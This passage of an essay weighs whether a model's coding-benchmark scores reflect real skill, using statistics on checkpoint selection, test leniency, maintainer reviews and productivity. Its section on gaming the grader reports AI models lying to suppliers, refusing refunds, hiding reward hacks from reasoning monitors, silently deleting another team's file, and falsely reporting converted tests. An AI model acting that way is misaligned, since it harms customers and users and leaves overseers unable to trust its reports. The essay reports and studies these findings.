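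*σ* ∫ *n* *x* *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*.

*φ*(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a checkpoint falls below *x*. The formula adds up all the ways one of the *n* checkpoints can land at *x* while the other *n* − 1 land below it. For ten checkpoints, the integral is 1.54. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will be about 3.1 points too high on average, even though the team gains nothing by choosing it.

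| Checkpoints compared | Expected excess in the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Most of the excess comes from the first few comparisons. Testing a hundred checkpoints instead of ten adds only about two points.

The practice is more defensible when the checkpoints differ in real ability, as they do in practice. If their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the scores rises to √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the best of ten should score about 4.4 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, so the team has found a better model but overestimates how much better it is.

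Argon led Opus 5.5 by 3.7 points on DeepSWE, and choosing the checkpoint with the best DeepSWE score out of ten could account for most of that lead. If Google chose Argon based on other tests, its DeepSWE score doesn't have this bias. Checkpoints saved close together also share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so choosing among ten of them may raise the score only as much as choosing among three or four unrelated ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have to choose among checkpoints too, and a similar bias in their scores would cancel some of Google's.

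Repeating the test would catch only part of the problem. If the winning checkpoint had a lucky run, its score will probably fall the second time. But if it happened to suit DeepSWE's 113 tasks, it will do well on them every time, and only new tasks will lower its score. An outside tester who confirmed Google's 77.9% on the same tasks would rule out a lucky run, but the checkpoint might still just happen to suit those tasks.

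The best-known evidence of this practice concerns chat models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the public voting site now called Arena before it released Llama 4. Companies could leave unflattering results unpublished. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 8 points on the site's Elo scale, the highest score should be about two standard deviations, or 16 points, too high. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site disputed parts of their account.

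It is unknown how many checkpoints of Argon Google compared, or which test it used to choose among them. Google reportedly discarded several candidates for its previous flagship, so it probably compared versions of Argon too, but any careful developer would do that.

### Tests that let bad code through

An automatic test checks only particular cases. For the online shop that charges the wrong tax on discounted goods, the benchmark would count the task as solved if an agent's fix got every tested purchase right, even if the shop still charged the wrong tax on refunds.

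If a model properly solves a share *p* of the tasks, and the tests accept a share *a* of its bad solutions, its score will be

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If a benchmark's tests let through one bad solution in five, a model that properly solves 70% of the tasks would score 76%, and one that solves 60% would score 68%. The weaker model gains more because it produces more bad solutions, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. Lax tests therefore can't easily put a worse model ahead of a better one, but they can make it look nearly as good, and programmers will notice the difference when they use it. A worse model could still outscore a better one if its mistakes happened to be the kind the tests miss and the better model's mistakes were more obvious.

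Researchers can find lax tests, which accept wrong code, by writing additional tests or having people read the solutions that passed. OpenAI did neither in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers looked at tasks that o3 often failed, so they found tests that reject correct code. Lax tests would mostly have been among the tasks that o3 passed, so the audit doesn't show how common they are.

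DeepSWE's handwritten tests should help here. Nobody has published a review of the code from Argon's passing attempts, so the number of bad solutions among them is unknown. The low score on FrontierCode is the closest thing to evidence, but code that a maintainer would reject can still work, and DeepSWE only tests whether code works.

### Models that game the grader

Faulty tests reward bad code by accident, but a model can also find and exploit the faults. Researchers call this reward hacking. In programming, it can mean deleting a failing test or writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, which raises the score without completing the task.

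On the day Google announced Argon, the testing company Andon Labs published an example of a related habit, pursuing a score at other people's expense. The example comes from the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation with no programming in it. A model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. For one simulated year it finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with customers, some of whom demand refunds. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, so each refund lowers its score and it gets no credit for honesty.

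Argon came third, behind OpenAI's Astra and GPT-6 Sol, a result Andon Labs called a huge leap for Google. But Wright reports that Argon invented confirmation emails, exploited mistakes in invoices, lied to suppliers and refused to pay refunds. Andon Labs published part of Argon's written reasoning, in which the model decided to ignore a customer who had bought a defective item, because a refund would reduce its balance.

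Six days earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had described lies by three other new models. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had plainly made the number up. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Opus still finished the year with an average of only $9,235, while Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, made the most of any model, at $15,515. Argon's third place implies a balance between $11,182 and $14,428, the averages of the models then ranked just below and above it. It is unclear how much of that came from cheating.

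Argon's instructions made profit the only measure, the customers were simulated, and no rule required refunds, so Argon arguably did as it was told. Most people who took a job on those terms would still assume that they had to refund customers for defective goods. A programmer who asks an agent to make the tests pass relies on the same kind of unspoken assumption, that the agent won't delete the tests.

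Google has published two findings about shortcuts, only one of which concerns Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) wrote in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the safety post that accompanied the general release, that Argon had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses such behaviour as "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. The post is direct evidence that Argon sometimes tried to cheat in training, but it doesn't cover the benchmark runs behind Google's scores. If the attempts were as rare in those runs, they could hardly have moved a score by several points.

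The more alarming numbers came from a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In that run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but the features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level.

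The model had learned to stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, and it took more of them than before. This makes cheating harder to detect, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the simplest ways to catch it. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship before Argon, had more control over the content of its reasoning than any current model. That control could make it easier for a model to leave out a shortcut, although Cheng does not suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so.

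In a newer test, the security company Gray Swan put models, including Argon's smaller relative Gemini 3.8 Flash, through 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a forbidden shortcut. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Flash and Argon come from the same company and probably share some training, so the result is a good reason to run the test on Argon. It can't replace that test, because models from one company can differ widely, as when GPT-6 Sol lied to its suppliers and Astra did not.

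DeepSWE leaves less room for cheating than most of these settings. Its hidden tests run on a fresh copy of the project, so an agent would gain nothing by tampering with the test machine. There is no public evidence that Argon got any of its DeepSWE points by deceiving the grader.

In daily work the programmer has to judge whether a coding agent has succeeded, usually with only the agent's summary to go by. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test that kept failing, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. At a rate of 2%, a programmer who starts ten sessions every working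 day would get a seriously misleading report about once a week. Few benchmarks would record it, since most grade the code and ignore the summary. The sessions took place before Argon's release, so the study can't show whether Argon misreports its success more or less often than other models.

### The skill that comes with the score

People who train models for benchmarks can reasonably reply that a good benchmark consists of real work. A model that practises adding features to unfamiliar projects, as DeepSWE requires, becomes a better programmer, whatever the company's motive. Even OpenAI, which gave up on SWE-bench Verified, wrote that the benchmark was at first a strong signal of progress.

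Google's results support the reply up to a point. Argon scored more than 50 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, which have different makers and test different kinds of work. A gain on only one test would suggest that the company had trained for that test. Argon also sped up a large program overnight for Google Cloud, working on code that had not been prepared for grading in a benchmark. None of the mechanisms above could produce all of these results without a large gain in ability.

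But the reply applies only to the skills that the benchmark requires. DeepSWE doesn't score whether a page is well proportioned, so training on similar tasks would do little to improve Argon's front-end design. Google could have made the model much better at programming while barely improving that weakness.

Practice on benchmark-style problems can teach a model to cheat as well as to code. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the scoring program can distinguish real repairs from fake ones, the model mostly learns to make real ones. Otherwise it learns some of both, and each new round of training makes both more likely. How much useful skill a company's benchmark training produces therefore depends heavily on the quality of its scoring programs, which outsiders almost never see.

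If Argon's training built general skill, it should beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by a wide margin on private tests that appeared after both models had finished training, including tests that grade code quality. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, which would help to distinguish general skill from benchmaxxing. A wide margin on DeepSWE but a narrow one on the private tests would be the clearest sign yet that the two insiders who suspected benchmaxxing were right.

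## What everyday programming asks for that coding tests leave out

A model with genuine benchmark scores can still disappoint at work, because much of a programmer's job comes before the code runs and after it passes its tests. Somebody has to work out what the request means, and colleagues have to read the code and maintain it for years.

### A settings page, from request to maintained code

Suppose a company runs an app for booking tennis courts, and a product manager writes to a developer, "Can we add a settings page so people can turn off the reminder emails?" The developer passes the message to a coding agent.

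The message leaves most of the decisions open. It doesn't mention whether the phone app needs the page, or what should happen to the emails that tell customers a club has cancelled their booking. A customer who stops getting those emails may drive to a locked court. A good colleague would ask about the cancellation emails and settle the rest by looking at how the app already works. An agent that guesses may write good code that does the wrong thing. Benchmark builders have to settle such questions in the task description, because it would be unfair to fail a solution for making a reasonable guess.

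The agent then builds the page, stores each customer's choice in the database, and makes the mailing program check that choice before sending anything. Automated tests are good at checking this part. They can switch the reminders off, reload the page to see whether the choice was saved, run the nightly mailing and count the emails. They can also confirm that one customer can't change another's settings and that people can still book a court.

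Appearance is harder to test. The switch may sit half off the screen on a small phone, or the page may be a slightly different blue from the rest of the app. Some testing tools compare screenshots with an approved picture, but a new page doesn't have one, so somebody has to open the page and look.

The code also has to fit the app, which may already have a standard switch and function for saving preferences. An agent that doesn't find them will write its own, and the page will work just as well. But if the team changes how the app saves preferences a year later and overlooks that page, it will keep saving them the old way.

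A colleague has to review the agent's change before it reaches customers. The change might be 150 lines long if the agent reused the existing parts, or 900 if it wrote everything from scratch. Both versions get the same score on the tests, but at 400 lines an hour, the shorter one takes 23 minutes to review and the longer one takes two and a quarter hours.

Six months later, the clubs want reminders by text message. If the agent stored a separate choice for each kind of message, a developer only has to add one more. If it stored a single yes-or-no value named "emails_off", the developer first has to convert every customer's record. Either design would have passed tests written for the original request.

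### How often maintainers reject code that passes

Epoch AI has called the set-up of SWE-bench Verified realistic because a model starts with what a maintainer would see. The grading is less realistic, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much that matters by asking maintainers to judge the models' code.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the review a little easier than in real life.

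Some maintainers are stricter than others, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate was 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because it rests on 47 changes. If the true figure were 61%, the gap would still be about 20 points.

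Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere, and some didn't properly fix the problem, although they had passed the tests. How often each happened depended on the model. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, so they would look nearly equal in a benchmark table. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality.

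METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. Google Cloud's second attempt with Argon on the Agent Development Kit went better, probably because the engineers supplied their written guidelines.

The human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average, far fewer than a settings page would need. METR also did not test Argon, and the newest model it did test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out a year before Argon. Argon's low score on FrontierCode, a test built around the same question, is more direct evidence about Argon.

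### More code and fewer people reading it

METR paid its maintainers to read carefully. But in most companies the reviewers are colleagues with their own work to do, and coding agents give them more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. The developers used the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor, with no limit on spending. The study ended five months before Google announced Argon.

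The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. AI did not account for all of the increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and with the output of other developers at the company in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers came to cover 84%. The number of changes that passed without a human reviewer's comment therefore roughly quadrupled.

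This barely showed in the usual measures of quality. Developers merged nearly the same share of pull requests as before and didn't later reverse a larger share of them. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that a merge rate means little once review has become lenient or automatic. The count of reversals, like Google's rollback figures for Argon, also misses code that works but is hard to read.

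AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision.

The tools raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, a developer adding a settings page to a ten-year-old app should probably expect less help than one starting a new app.

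Evidence on whether AI-written code is harder to maintain is mixed. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that agent-written code needed more rewriting and that AI tools left technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. But in a controlled experiment they also cite, developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code.

### From more code to finished software

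If review and other human work slow a project down, finished software should increase less than code does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who didn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

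The gains shrank at each step towards a product that someone can use.

| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% or 30% |

Quartz (2026) and LeadDev both report a 20% rise in releases, while MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports 30%. The researchers may have revised the figure after the paper's first version in May. Either increase is a small fraction of the rise in commits.

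Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak link. AI speeds up some stages of the work, and people remain the limit on the others. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity and equal weights, output is

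(½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and *H* stays the same, output grows by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but it shows how a huge increase in code can produce so few extra releases.

The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Total use is a harsh test of the code, since people have limited time for apps, however well written. The study appeared four months before Argon and doesn't cover it. It also doesn't show that one model's code is harder to release than another's.

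### How success varies with the kind of work

An average can also hide large differences between jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents used by the company's researchers finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate from 1 August to 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The agents presumably ran on OpenAI's own models, so Argon was very unlikely to be among them.

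A researcher who gives the agents nine monitoring jobs for every job on serving code would see them succeed 74% of the time. A colleague with the opposite mix would see them succeed 30% of the time, so the two could disagree about how well the same agents work and both be right.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) states in its headline that the agents stumble on core software engineering, and in its summary that they fail 75% of the harder coding tasks. The summary overstates the result, because that 75% would also include an agent that finished the code after one hint from a researcher.

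On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the rise doesn't measure ability alone. People learn what a tool is good at and stop using it for other tasks, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

Google has published internal data too, in Argon's model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with forecasts of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. A forecast based on benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, at a success rate of 80%. Naam calculates that this is 177 times Google's internal figure and 133 times OpenAI's. By that calculation, Google's agents reached 80% only on tasks that would take a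 person about nine minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks of about twelve minutes.

Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, and the nine minutes support his argument. They come from Argon's model card, so they probably describe Argon, and if so they are the only figures here on how it does at real work. They don't show that Argon is worse than its rivals, and the three-minute gap between Google's and OpenAI's agents means very little, because the companies gave them different tasks and may have judged success differently. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete as asked, an objection that Naam discusses.

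### Why small lapses matter on long jobs

A developer also needs to know whether a model that does a task correctly today will do it correctly tomorrow. Google researchers studied this with very easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

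The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model, which reached 92.4%, wasn't one of Google's, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The exam consists of single questions with no tools or programming, so it doesn't measure how consistent any of these models is as a coding agent.

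The same problem is worse for an agent, because a long job gives it many chances to make a mistake. If a job has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps that each succeed 96% of the time, this is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 82% | 44% | 13% |
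| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

Two models that get each step right 96% and 98% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps. On a 20-step job, the first would finish less than half the time and the second about two-thirds of the time.

Real agents should do better than the formula predicts, for two reasons. First, they can notice and fix their mistakes, and good tests in the project help them do so. An agent that fixes half of its errors gets 98% of steps right instead of 96%. Second, mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose an agent gets every step right in the half of a team's jobs that are most familiar, and 92% of steps right in the rest. Its average is still 96%, but it would complete 59% of all 20-step jobs, because many of its errors fall in jobs that would have failed anyway.

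The calculation doesn't apply to a DeepSWE score, which already measures whole jobs. But two models with the same pass rate can fail in different ways. One might always solve the same 78% of tasks and never solve the others, while another might have a 78% chance on every task. A developer can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but has to check the second model's work every time.

Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that checks its settings page by looking at a screenshot depends on visual perception. Weak perception may be one reason agents overlook a misplaced button, but it can't explain why Argon did worse than its rivals at web pages unless Argon's perception is also worse than theirs.

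### How a company can compare models on its own work

A company choosing between Argon and another model can test both on its own code. It can count how many of each model's changes reviewers merge, measure how long developers spend on corrections, or have reviewers compare the results without knowing which model wrote them.

For a blind comparison, the company might take 100 jobs that its developers recently finished, including some front-end work, and restore the code to its state before each one. Both models then get the same request, harness and budget. The developer who maintains that code sees the two results without the models' names and picks the one they would rather merge. METR's study is a useful template, especially because it mixed in human work to measure how strict the reviewers were.

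Reviewing 200 changes at 20 minutes each takes 67 hours of skilled time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the winner's share is about 5 points, so the company could be fairly confident in a result of 60 to 40. To be as confident in a result of 55 to 45, it would need about 400 comparisons. Reviewers may also recognise a model by its habits, such as how it writes comments, and they judge a first attempt that in practice they might have sent back with a note. They also can't see how the code will hold up in six months.

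Merge rates are easy to collect because the company already has the records, but they are also easy to misread. Developers may give the hardest jobs to the model they trust most, which can leave the better model with the lower rate. The company can prevent this by assigning models to jobs at random, though some developers will complain. Even then, if reviewers merge 75% of one model's changes and 70% of the other's, the company needs about 640 changes from each model for the gap to reach two standard errors. Merge rates are also only as reliable as the reviews that produce them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merge rates stayed nearly flat while people read less and less of the code.

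Time spent on corrections comes closest to what a company pays for. If reviewing a change takes *r* minutes, developers accept a share *m* of the changes as they are, and each of the others needs *c* minutes of repair, the average job costs

*r* + (1 − *m*)*c*

minutes of human time. Suppose developers need 20 minutes to review one model's work, accept 70% of it and spend an hour repairing each of the rest. That averages 38 minutes a job. Another model's work might take 15 minutes to review and half an hour to repair, with only 60% accepted. It averages 27 minutes, so the model with the lower merge rate is the better buy. (These numbers are invented.)

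Such figures are hard to collect. Developers have to log their time, which they do badly, and should include the time they spend fixing faults weeks later. A few disastrous jobs can dominate the average. A study by He and colleagues found that a developer's output was about 1.5 times its old level three months after adopting AI and twice its old level after nine, so a two-week trial will tend to favour whichever tool the team already knows. A trial long enough to correct for this would outlast Argon, which Google replaced in the Gemini app after five weeks.
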